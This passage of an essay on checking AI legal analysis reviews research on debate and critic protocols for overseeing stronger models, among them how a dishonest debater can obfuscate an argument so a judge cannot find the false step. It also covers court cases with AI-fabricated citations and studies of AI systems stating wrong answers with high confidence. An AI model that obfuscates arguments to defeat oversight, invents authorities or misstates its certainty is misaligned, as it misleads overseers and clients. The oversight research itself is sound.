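In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured how much a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. The stronger model answered 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles and argued for each answer. The weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In one version, it read only the stronger model's argument. In the other, it also read the argument of a critic that was free to agree or disagree. The scoring gave equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

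The critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, though one of these gains shrank to about 7 points with simpler instructions. It made no difference in the other two pairs. Where the critic helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong answers that judges approved, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making them reject many more of the right ones.

Pairs benefited only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. One judge that did not benefit, a small OpenAI model, worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

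Further argument had no measurable benefit. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who saw the full debate. A checker with an hour can therefore reasonably ask for one critique and spend the time investigating it instead of reading several rounds of rebuttal.

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and a program or puzzle has a definite answer that a legal memo may lack. Still, it is useful to check whether a legal critic meets the two conditions. A capable model with a database is probably better than a non-specialist at spotting a bad memo, so the first condition will often hold. The second is harder to meet, because a non-specialist can look up a decision that the critic names but may have no way to test the objection that "discovery" means noticing a symptom.

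When the critics in the experiment made mistakes, they usually approved a wrong answer rather than inventing an objection. If legal critics behave the same way, their objections deserve attention, but their approval is weak evidence that the memo is sound.

### How weaker judges handle an argument

A human judge often knows which answer the AI system prefers, and may trust that answer too much. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with questions that included contract law, evidence law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four questions with two possible answers. Participants could question GPT-3.5, and were told that it was usually but not always correct. It answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Before they began, half of the participants also read arguments that GPT-3.5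 had written for both answers.

After talking to the model, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its original answer. Reading both arguments made no reliable difference overall, but participants who had read them did better on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. The result is still encouraging, because checking is meant to catch the model's errors.

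Participants who read both arguments also gave less accurate estimates of how likely their own answers were to be right. The others trusted the model more, which made their estimates more accurate because the model was right three times out of four. A second set of arguments can make a checker doubt correct answers as well as wrong ones.

In another experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar topics. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. This group got 73% right, against 74% for the others, so the list did not help. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. These results combine all four topics, so they do not show whether the legal questions were easier or harder to check.

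Human judges did better in a newer experiment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that people's accuracy improved after debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though that fall could be due to chance.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often debate leads to successful oversight as the debaters become more capable than the judge. It measured capability with Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess, based here on which chatbot's answers people preferred. A 400-point gap means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. At that gap, debate had an estimated 51.7% chance of successful oversight, compared with 50% for a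 judge who flipped a coin.

This estimate comes from curves fitted to debates on general-knowledge questions, not law, and the models are now old. The same curves showed that more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters did not win more often. A checker may therefore gain more from a better judge than they lose from a more eloquent memo, at least on general-knowledge questions.

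Rules that reward winning may be part of the problem. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead asked two models that disagreed to find the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depended. After each exchange, a model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then read the discussion.

The test used 620 difficult exam questions on which the two models initially disagreed and exactly one was right. Weak AI judges answered only about 20% correctly alone. They answered 49.2% correctly after a conventional debate, 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two models, and 62.1% after a discussion of the crux. In a comparison of judges of different strengths, the weakest scored 6.3 percentage points higher with the new method than with debate, while stronger judges scored about 3 to 4 points lower.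 Some questions came from a collection that includes legal material, but there was no separate result for law.

The judges contributed little to these results. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap", which, judging from their figures, happened on about a third of the questions. A judge who always followed the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the new method, although a checker may not know which model is better.

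For the memo, the crux of a disagreement between two models would be more useful than their eventual agreement. If they disagreed about late notice, they would probably trace the disagreement to the meaning of "discovery". If one model then changed its answer to match the other's, a checker who saw only the final answer wouldn't know they had disagreed. The checker should therefore ask for the crux even when the models end up agreeing, and take it to a lawyer.

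### When nobody can locate the false step

A debate narrows a dispute to a claim that the judge can check, but this works only if the opponent can find the false claim. An opponent may know that a long argument is wrong without knowing where. AI researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unprompted in debate experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains that a dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that an honest opponent cannot find the error.

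A memo with 40 necessary steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, is slightly more likely than not to contain an error, but the opponent may have no reason to suspect any one step more than another. If it has to attack one step, it will usually choose a sound one and lose. Letting it win by saying "There must be a mistake somewhere" would be no better, because it could say the same about any long argument, including a sound one.

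In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, one model, the prover, splits the argument into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover then has to choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The estimator does not have to find the mistake, because it wins if neither model can locate one.

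In the 40-step memo, the estimator could give every step a probability of 98%. Each figure looks reasonable, but together they imply that the argument is more likely to be wrong than right. To defend the argument, the prover would have to show that a particular figure was too low, for example by producing the decision that supports that step.

The protocol requires the prover to find a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change much when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. The 40-step argument is unstable because lowering each step's chance of being right from 99.9% to 98% lowers the whole argument's chance from about 96% to 45%. An honest prover with a stable argument can win, and an honest estimator can defeat false arguments on average without needing much more computing power than the prover. However, some correct but unstable arguments lose. Brown-Cohen and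 colleagues first published the protocol in 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in their definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. The first debater splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent can either win the debate by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to a few errors, or choose one subclaim to examine further. A human judges the last subclaim.

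Their example is a claim that counts as true if most published papers support it. The first debater says that two-thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, no more than half of the papers really support it, so the debater must be wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers. An opponent who picks at random from the supposedly supportive two-thirds then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one:

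(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

If the debater instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single error among those 50 would reverse the result. The opponent might have to check them all to find it, so the rules let the opponent win by pointing out how fragile the majority is.

This can save a great deal of work when arguments have several levels. Suppose each claim rests on 99 subclaims, and this repeats for three levels, giving about 970,000 claims at the bottom. If each level has a 1 in 4 chance of choosing a false claim, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom. About 190 runs would be enough for a 95% chance of exposing the error.

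Li and colleagues' guarantee applies to each question, not just on average. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better for these problems if it can learn about human judgment only by asking the judge questions. The results for both protocols are mathematical, so someone still has to test how well people and AI systems can carry them out.

These protocols work worst on arguments in which every step must hold, and legal arguments often have this structure because every element of a statutory test must be met. If one of 40 necessary steps is false and the checker has no clue which, picking a step at random gives a 1 in 40 chance of finding the error, which is no better than an ordinary spot-check. A separate argument for the conclusion, such as one based on the seller's concealment of the defect, would make the conclusion less likely to fail because of a single error.

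The mathematics also treats the judge's answer to each final question as correct, which is doubtful when the question is what "discovery" means.

### How much agreement between models proves

The strongest legal evidence in this area concerns comparing independent answers, which requires no debate. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) used 5,314 passages from US court opinions in which a court had cited a case and summarized its holding. With the summary hidden, a model had to pick the right holding from five candidates. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct response was "none of these".

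When the right holding was missing, six conventional language models picked a wrong one in 37.8% to 85.6% of passages, depending on the model. Demir also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30.1% of passages where the right one was missing, but it also answered "none" in 26.2% of passages where the right one was present.

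Demir then combined two models. The system accepted an answer from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash only if Perplexity's pplx-decider, a decision model, gave the same one. Otherwise a person would review the passage. On the 3,720 passages used for this comparison, the results were:

| | Gemini alone | Gemini, accepted only if pplx-decider agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Unnecessary reviews | 3.0% | 12.7% |
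| Correct results | 78.5% | 78.0% |

The second model added only about 1% to the computing required, but it quadrupled the number of unnecessary reviews, those where the right holding was among the options. A lawyer would probably accept the extra reviews, because looking up a case takes minutes and a wrong citation may lead to sanctions. Someone without a lawyer may have nobody to check the doubtful passages.

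The errors that went undetected were the ones both models made. On the full test, pplx-decider chose a wrong holding in about 26% of passages. If its mistakes had been unrelated to Gemini's, it would have repeated at most about 26% of Gemini's mistakes, but it repeated about 51%. Some passages are harder than others for any model. In one, all six conventional models chose the same wrong holding, so a checker who polled all six would have found no disagreement.

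Shared training is another reason models make the same mistakes. Developers train their models on much of the same text and often use one model's output to train another. Demir, for example, trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to match Jev's probabilities. The copy was right 63.8% of the time and Jev 63.9%, and they picked wrong holdings at almost the same rate. Agreement between the two would add little evidence that an answer is correct, even though they have different names and developers.

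Suppose two models each answer the late-notice question correctly 80% of the time. The only possible answers are "in time" and "late", so the models agree whenever both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so about 6% of their agreed answers are wrong. If each model is wrong in half the cases where the other is wrong, 12.5% of the agreed answers are wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, 20% of the agreed answers are wrong, the same error rate as one model alone.

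A checker can make agreement more informative by choosing models from different developers, giving them different sources to search, and hiding the first answer from the second model. Comparing the models' reasons as well as their conclusions also helps. Two models might both answer "in time" when one counts from September and the other counts from March but treats seven months as acceptable. Comparing only their conclusions would miss that they disagree about both the start date and the time allowed.

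*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a set of test questions about Chinese, Californian and German law. A question went to human review only if three models from different developers agreed on both the answer and the supporting authorities. Two legally trained reviewers then checked every question that passed, because agreement between models "does not guarantee legal validity".

### The other side's lawyer

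Opposing counsel have advantages that a second model may lack. They know the other side's version of the facts, can search for authorities independently, and have a client who gains if the argument fails. In the trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, opposing counsel found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations, according to *Beyond the Mirage* from the New York State Bar Association.

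Opposing lawyers have missed errors that a simple lookup would have exposed. In *Dec v. Mullin* (2026), reproduced on FindLaw, an immigrant's lawyer filed a brief with two non-existent cases and a false quotation, and the government's lawyers did not notice. The federal appeals court reprimanded the immigrant's lawyer and wrote that the government's failure "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". The errors looked like AI hallucinations, but the lawyer denied using AI and thought the passage had come from an older brief. The court found the denial plausible.

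The government may have missed the errors because they were mainly in the support for an undisputed point, the standard of review (the rule for how closely an appeals court examines the decision below). An opponent has a motive to attack the points that could change the outcome, but little reason to spend a client's money checking the rest. An opponent's silence is therefore better evidence about the disputed points than about the others.

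Some courts have begun to expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a California appeal in which the court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award legal fees to the other side, which had not reported them. A Minnesota court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's non-existent cases. But National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear in an Adversary’s Brief* (2026) notes that the court in *Dec* did not create a formal duty to audit the other side's work. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a "slippery slope".

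In a former couple's dispute over a pet dog, fake citations got past both the opposing lawyer and the judge. One partner's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other partner's lawyer replied without noticing, then included the same cases in a draft order, which the judge adopted. The second partner appealed because the order relied on fake cases, but the appeals court held that he had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had submitted them.

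These cases show that a checker cannot assume a citation is real just because the other side has answered it. They do not show how often opponents catch errors, because errors that everybody misses never become known.

An opponent also has no reason to point out flaws that help its own case. If the refrigeration memo overlooked evidence that the seller had concealed the defect, the seller's lawyer would be unlikely to mention it. Opposing counsel looks for arguments that claim too much, and perhaps only the company's own side would notice an argument it should have made but didn't.

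Often no opponent checks the analysis. A defendant may never respond to a lawsuit, a couple may agree on divorce terms, or a judge may have to decide an urgent request before the other side can reply. An opponent without a lawyer may also lack the means to check the analysis. The refrigeration company would have no opponent checking the memo when it first received it, because the seller's lawyer would not see the argument until the company had decided to pursue the claim. Before then, the company could ask a second model, or preferably another lawyer, to argue the seller's case.

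## How well human reviewers catch errors

Every method so far leaves something for a person to judge. Someone has to read the case that a citation audit flags, or decide whether a critic's objection is right. The spot-check calculations assumed, for illustration, that a checker recognizes 90% of the false claims they read. An experiment on undefended lawsuits provides some measured rates.

### Reviewing debt claims with an AI assistant

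Defendants respond to 6% of the debt collection cases filed in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When a defendant doesn't respond, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, a win without a contest. The court then has to look for defects itself, because no opponent will. Its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen requirements in a file that averages 55 pages.

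Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases that the court had decided by default judgment, all brought by companies that buy old debts. In 4%, a major defect should have prevented the judgment. In another 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32%, it should have required the plaintiff to correct an error first.

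The researchers then built an AI assistant for the reviewers. For each requirement, it finds the pages likely to matter, and a language model (GPT-4.1) copies out the relevant quotations and tables. A program discards any that it cannot find in the original file. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and gives a short explanation with links to the remaining quotations. For example, one explanation gives the date of the debtor's last payment, and underneath is the sentence from page 2 of the complaint that states the date.

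To test the assistant, the researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and gave them real cases to review, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers randomly chose which students saw the assistant's recommendations. All the students judged the same seven requirements, and the researchers compared their answers with the majority view of three trained annotators.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement (a relative gain of 6.0%) and took 25.9% less time, a saving of about 13 seconds per requirement. In this table, the last two columns convert the published detection rates into counts:

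| Requirement | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Defects caught without AI | Defects caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports the last payment date, and the claim is not too old | 78% | 88% | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Evidence supports the balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Evidence supports the debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
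| Evidence supports every sale of the debt (chain of title) | 88% | 93% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The file shows that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | No defects | No defects |
| The file includes a valid sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | No defects | No defects |
| The plaintiff asks for no more than the complaint did | 90% | 91% | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

About nine-tenths of the reduction in mistakes came from fewer false alarms. Students with the assistant caught 75 of the 89 defects, compared with 67 for students without it. The published rates imply that students with the assistant wrongly rejected about 77 sound requirements, compared with about 144 for those without it. Fewer false alarms are useful to a court, but less reassuring to a checker who mainly worries about missing errors.

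The accuracy gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a particular fact. Checking chain of title takes more reasoning, because a debt may pass through several companies before one sues, and the reviewer has to follow each sale across documents and notice if proof of one is missing. Students caught half of these defects with or without the assistant. But there were only six, and catching three out of six is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. This result is a reason to test harder requirements, but it is too little evidence to show that the assistant doesn't help with them.

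Both groups used the same checklist, which split each requirement into smaller questions. The experiment therefore measures the effect of recommendations with quoted evidence, but not the benefit of splitting up the requirements. The checklist may well have helped both groups. Students without AI caught eight of 11 defects that should have ended a case, while the court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with such defects. But the students also had more than twice as much time as the court's staff, and people in an experiment may look harder for faults.

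### Over-reliance on the assistant

A reviewer over-relies on AI when they accept an incorrect output on a question they would have judged correctly unaided. This is hard to observe because the same person cannot review a case afresh both with and without the AI. Worledge and colleagues compared students who had the assistant with students who did not, on the requirements that the assistant got wrong. For example, if the assistant got 20 requirements wrong, and students judged 16 of them correctly without it but only 13 with it, the estimated over-reliance would be three requirements.

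Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they tended to do slightly worse on the requirements it got wrong than students who never saw its advice. When the assistant was right, students usually followed it and so avoided mistakes that the other group made. They avoided mistakes this way more often than they made them by relying on it too much, so the assistant improved accuracy overall.

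The students added little to the assistant's accuracy. Averaged over the seven requirements, students alone were right about 88% of the time, the assistant alone about 93%, and students using the assistant about 94%. On the last requirement in the table, the assistant alone did slightly better than the students who used it (93% against 91%). The court would have been almost as accurate if it had accepted every recommendation, although nobody could have known that without an answer key.

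A memo on late notice would probably be harder for reviewers to check. Nearly all the answers in the debt cases were in the file, whereas no document settles whether a court would count from March or September. The students also used the assistant for only a few hours. Someone who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations may stop opening the quotations. The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court that could detect this.

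### Revising finished work with AI

A lawyer who lets an AI system revise a document has a task similar to a checker's, because they must decide whether each change is an improvement. Four University of Minnesota law professors, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, included such a task in a randomized trial published in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*.

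About 100 second- and third-year law students worked on an unfamiliar area of law, restrictions that bind later owners of goods. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes the four stages:

1. Students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources and write a memo stating the rule. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other worked without AI.
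2. All students answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. All students had up to 60 minutes to write a second memo applying the rule to a client's problem, again without AI.
4. All students had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

The students who had used AI at the start did better in the third stage, although the professors had expected them to do worse because they would have absorbed less of the law. *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the American Arbitration Association's interview with Schwarcz, attributes this to the AI group's better first memos. The advantage disappeared once the researchers took the quality of those memos into account. The students seem to have understood the rule better and kept that understanding. It probably helped that they were instructed to read the sources, check Gemini's output against them and ask it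 follow-up questions.

One critic objected that the control group had too little time to absorb the sources. In a reply on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), Schwarcz pointed out that the sources totaled only 12 pages and that the control group used about 69 of its 75 minutes on average. That suggests most students could finish, although some might have done better with more time. The result also depends on someone having already chosen the right five sources, because even a student who understood all five perfectly would not notice that a controlling case was missing.

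According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, students who revised weaker memos often improved them, while those who revised stronger ones sometimes made them worse. The professors had expected nearly everyone to benefit. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with little time deferred to Gemini when it made small changes that blurred the memos' meaning. Writers may overlook such changes because they already know what they meant to say. But Schwarcz calls this explanation speculation.

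Part of the decline might have happened without AI. Marks depend partly on luck, so the highest-scoring memos will tend to score lower when someone grades a new version, and the lowest-scoring ones higher. To separate this from the effect of AI, the trial would have needed a group that revised without AI, but every student used Gemini in the last stage.

The trial still gives checkers a reason for caution, because the students had just written good memos on the same problem without help. If they let harmful changes through, a checker who could not have written the memo is unlikely to do better. Suppose a careful draft said that a court "may" count from September, and an AI system changed "may" to "will" while shortening the sentence. The citations would still be correct and the text would read more smoothly, but the client would no longer know about the risk.

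### What readers prefer and what they report

Several other studies examine how people respond to AI-written legal text, but none measures whether they can find errors in it.

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, showed UK adults 18 short legal problems, each with advice from either ChatGPT or a lawyer. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, from 1 to 9. Those who did not know the source gave ChatGPT's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. A second experiment with new participants found a smaller gap (7.08 against 6.82). When participants knew who had written each answer, the difference was not statistically significant.

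Readers can misplace their confidence in advice from either ChatGPT or a lawyer. In one problem, the council had refused permission for a metal fence. ChatGPT cited two planning statutes and recommended complying with the council. The lawyer answered that a fence within certain height limits needs no permission, whatever its material or color, unless the property is in a protected area or is a listed building. Each participant saw only one answer, so someone who read ChatGPT's would have had no reason to suspect that the fence might not need permission.

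In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 contract law professors wrote short answers to typical student questions, then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI answer to the professor's in about 75% of 2,918 comparisons. The professors chose the answer they would rather give a student, and did not mark either one as correct or incorrect.

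The professors could also flag an answer as likely to mislead a student or hinder learning, which is closer to detecting errors. They flagged 3.53% of AI answers and 12.06% of their colleagues' answers. But the researchers had no separate list of misleading answers, so a fluent answer with a subtle mistake would have counted as harmless if the professor missed it, and nobody knows how often that happened. Longer answers won more often, although length and other features of style explained only part of the preference for AI. Professors whose own answers won most often were no less likely than their colleagues to prefer AI answers.

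The AI answers may have been better, which would justify the professors' preference. A reader's approval is no reason for a checker to dismiss AI advice, but it gives little information about whether a particular answer contains an error.

Survey answers about how often people check AI output depend on memory and honesty. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports a survey of 380 law students in India. About 53% said they only sometimes verified AI output, and 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Most (82%) knew that submitting invented cases could lead to punishment for contempt of court.

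Students who had come across fake citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, while those who had never come across one rated theirs at 2.8. John and colleagues suggest that a bad experience may make students more careful. But students who check more citations will also find more fakes, so the relationship could equally run the other way. Some students who reported never encountering a fake may have read several without looking them up. The study used a convenience sample, so the percentages may not hold for Indian law students generally.

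The same paper shows why readers should not rely on how sure an AI system sounds. The researchers gave three systems 60 contract law problems and asked each to rate its confidence in its answers from 1 to 10. Meta AI got 19 problems wrong and rated its confidence at 9 or 10 on all of them, so a reader who checked only the answers that sounded doubtful would have missed every mistake. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got seven wrong and rated its confidence that high on four of those. The prompt told the systems to answer like a supreme court judge and give a definite verdict, which may have raised the ratings, and newer models may judge their own certainty better.

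### When each reviewer relies on another

Court records describe review under ordinary working conditions, including deadlines and colleagues who assume someone else has checked the work. They cannot show how often review fails, because they omit the fake citations that lawyers catch before filing.

In the trademark case *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a lawyer relied entirely on software to review a brief. Of the 60 cases in the brief, 14 did not exist, and a lawyer for another defendant reported the fake citations. Judge Failla's opinion includes the filing lawyer's account of the review. The lawyer had no Westlaw or Lexis subscription and said there was no time to visit a law library that offered free access. Instead, the lawyer ran arguments through the research tool vLex, put the brief through an AI citation checker called Paxton AI, and then had AI check it again. The lawyer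 admitted never having fully checked the citations personally.

The lawyer claimed that the automated checks had introduced the errors, but Judge Failla did not believe him and concluded that AI had invented the cases. Either way, almost a quarter of the cases in the brief were fake after three rounds of automated review. The extra rounds helped so little because nobody opened the cases, which would have exposed the problem at once. After two more filings with false citations, the judge entered default judgment against the lawyer's client. In October 2026, the court also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had reported the errors, according to National Law Review (2026).

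In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, an Illinois case, several lawyers reviewed a court filing drafted partly with ChatGPT, and none of them checked the authorities. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* reports that the partner who used ChatGPT had eleven years' experience and knew that other partners would review the work. They did, but the lead lawyer did not consider checking the cases part of the final review. The firm's policy required whoever used AI to check its output meticulously, which left the whole task to the partner, who had not done it.

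The lead lawyer at first described the problem as one bad citation out of 58. The other side then found 14 places where the cited cases did not support the claims attached to them, including invented quotations and holdings. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the drafting partner $10,000, mainly faulting the lawyers for being slow to find and disclose the full extent of the errors. One fake citation is therefore a reason to audit the rest of the document, since the same drafting process produced all of it.

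A second reviewer adds protection only if they check the work themselves. If two lawyers each rely on the other to check, any fabrications go undetected even though both lawyers have approved the document.

Even a large firm with written procedures can miss AI-generated errors. In a letter to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) acknowledged that an emergency motion it had filed nine days earlier contained AI hallucinations. Its lawyers had not followed the firm's AI rules. According to the part of the letter quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, the firm's general procedure for reviewing citations did not catch the errors either. The opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them. A checker who receives a document from a reputable firm can learn more by asking who opened the cited cases than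 by knowing that the firm has a review policy.

### Changing the review task

If reviewers often do not open the sources, one remedy is to put the relevant passage next to each claim. The debt experiment is encouraging, but it cannot show what effect the quotations had, because no group saw the assistant's recommendations without them. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier, more directly relevant studies, most of them not about law. In those studies, explaining an AI system's reasoning could make people more likely to accept its mistakes, while giving them evidence to check its answers could reduce over-reliance.

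*Building a better lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and Norkute, 2024) compared two ways of using AI to help 206 law students read complaints, the documents that begin lawsuits. The AI either highlighted passages in the complaint or wrote a summary of it. According to Worledge and colleagues' paper, highlighting cut the students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting keeps readers in the original document, where the surrounding sentences can correct a misleading selection. However, the experiment measured how well students completed their tasks and did not plant errors for them to find.

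For the refrigeration memo, quotations would help most with the misrepresented authority. A checker who sees the court's words beside the memo's description may notice that they don't match. The quotation has to come from the original opinion, which is why the debt assistant's program searched the file for every passage before displaying it. But the AI system still chooses which passages to show. It could support its September date with an accurate quotation from the engineer's report and never show the maintenance log from March. The missing controlling decision would not appear either, because no claim in the memo cites it.

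Reviewers could also reach their own answer before they see the AI's. A supervising partner could read the facts of the late-notice dispute, write down when the notice period probably began, and then open the memo. If the partner wrote "March" and the memo assumes September, the difference is hard to overlook. A non-specialist could do the same for the facts, but on many of the legal points would have no answer of their own to compare with the memo's.

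The case for having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer rests mostly on indirect evidence. None of the legal experiments described above compared this order with the reverse. In the debt experiment, students who never saw the assistant's advice correctly judged some requirements on which its mistakes misled others, so recording an answer first might preserve some correct judgments. But the assistant corrected more mistakes than it caused, and a reviewer who always kept their first answer would lose that benefit. The first answer is more useful for identifying disagreements, which the reviewer can then settle by checking the file.

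The Minnesota trial suggests that thinking first is not enough. Students spent up to an hour on their own analysis before Gemini revised it, and some of the best memos still got worse. A writer can compare the two versions change by change and keep the original wording wherever the revision alters the meaning. Midwest Frontier AI reports that the professors who ran the trial also recommend that lawyers avoid using AI under artificially tight deadlines or when mentally tired. The trial did not vary deadlines or fatigue, so this advice rests on the professors' interpretation of what went wrong in the last 20 minutes.

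## Questions of interpretation with no agreed answer

The memo about the refrigeration system counts the notice period from September, when the engineer told the company what was wrong. The company could lose because of that start date, even if every citation supporting it is accurate.

"Discovery" could mean noticing a symptom (March), learning the cause (September), or reaching the point when a reasonable buyer would have found the defect, whatever this buyer knew. Lawyers call the third constructive knowledge. If a careful company would have called an engineer within a month of the first drift, the period began in April and the company waited about six months.

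There are good arguments for more than one of these. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law whose sales rules nearly every US state has adopted, gives buyers a reasonable time after they discover "or should have discovered" a breach. The memo's invented statute refers only to discovery. The company's lawyer would argue that the legislators left out "or should have discovered" on purpose. The seller's lawyer would reply that notice lets a seller inspect and repair goods quickly, and that a buyer should not be able to delay the deadline by failing to investigate.

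Neither a formal encoding of the rule nor a random sample of the memo's claims can settle which argument is better.

### Correct, defensible or likely to win

Before testing the memo's reading of "discovery", the checker has to choose a standard, because a reading can meet one standard and fail another. The checker can test whether the reading is correct (it states what the law requires), defensible (a competent lawyer could argue for it in good faith), or a good forecast of what the court will do.

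A lawyer filing a brief needs only a defensible reading. In US federal courts, Rule 11 allows a lawyer to rely on existing law or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing it, and counting from September would easily qualify. A company deciding whether to pay for a lawsuit needs a forecast, because losing is expensive even when the argument is defensible. The judge has to aim for the correct reading. Linna and Linna point out that a judge has to decide the case even when the law is unclear, while a scholar may leave the question open.

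Forecasts can depend on factors that don't belong in a legal argument, such as which judge hears the case. *The Judge Variable* (2025) proposes training separate models on individual judges' past decisions and comparing their predictions for the same case. Such models might predict that the company would win before one judge and lose before another. That would be useful to the company but would not show which judge was right.

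Forecasts are also easier to check than claims about correctness, at least when there are many of them. If an adviser gives each of 100 clients a 70% chance of winning, about 70 should win. A single case is much weaker evidence of the adviser's accuracy, since clients with a 70% chance still lose three times in ten.

The memo concludes without qualification that the company gave notice in time. A reader would take that as a statement of the law or a confident forecast, but the sources behind it may show only that the argument is respectable. Even a checker who knows no sales law can notice this gap and ask which of these three claims is intended.

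### Hart, Dworkin and the right answer

Legal philosophers have long disagreed about whether a disputed legal text has a correct reading. H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have a core of settled meaning and a fringe where their application is uncertain. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is much less clear whether it covers an electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty "open texture".

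Hart thought better drafting could reduce open texture but not remove it, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have considered whether quiet matters more than a child's enjoyment of a toy car. When the case arises, the court has to choose. Hart thought judges should give reasons for such choices and that earlier cases would guide them, but that existing law did not dictate the result. He also thought most applications of most rules were clear.

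On this view, there may be no correct answer about March and September until a court gives one. Some readings would still be plainly wrong, such as that a buyer discovers a defect only on hiring a lawyer. But if the dispute falls in the uncertain area, a memo that presents September as the law is mistaken even if the court later chooses September, because the question was still open when the memo was written.

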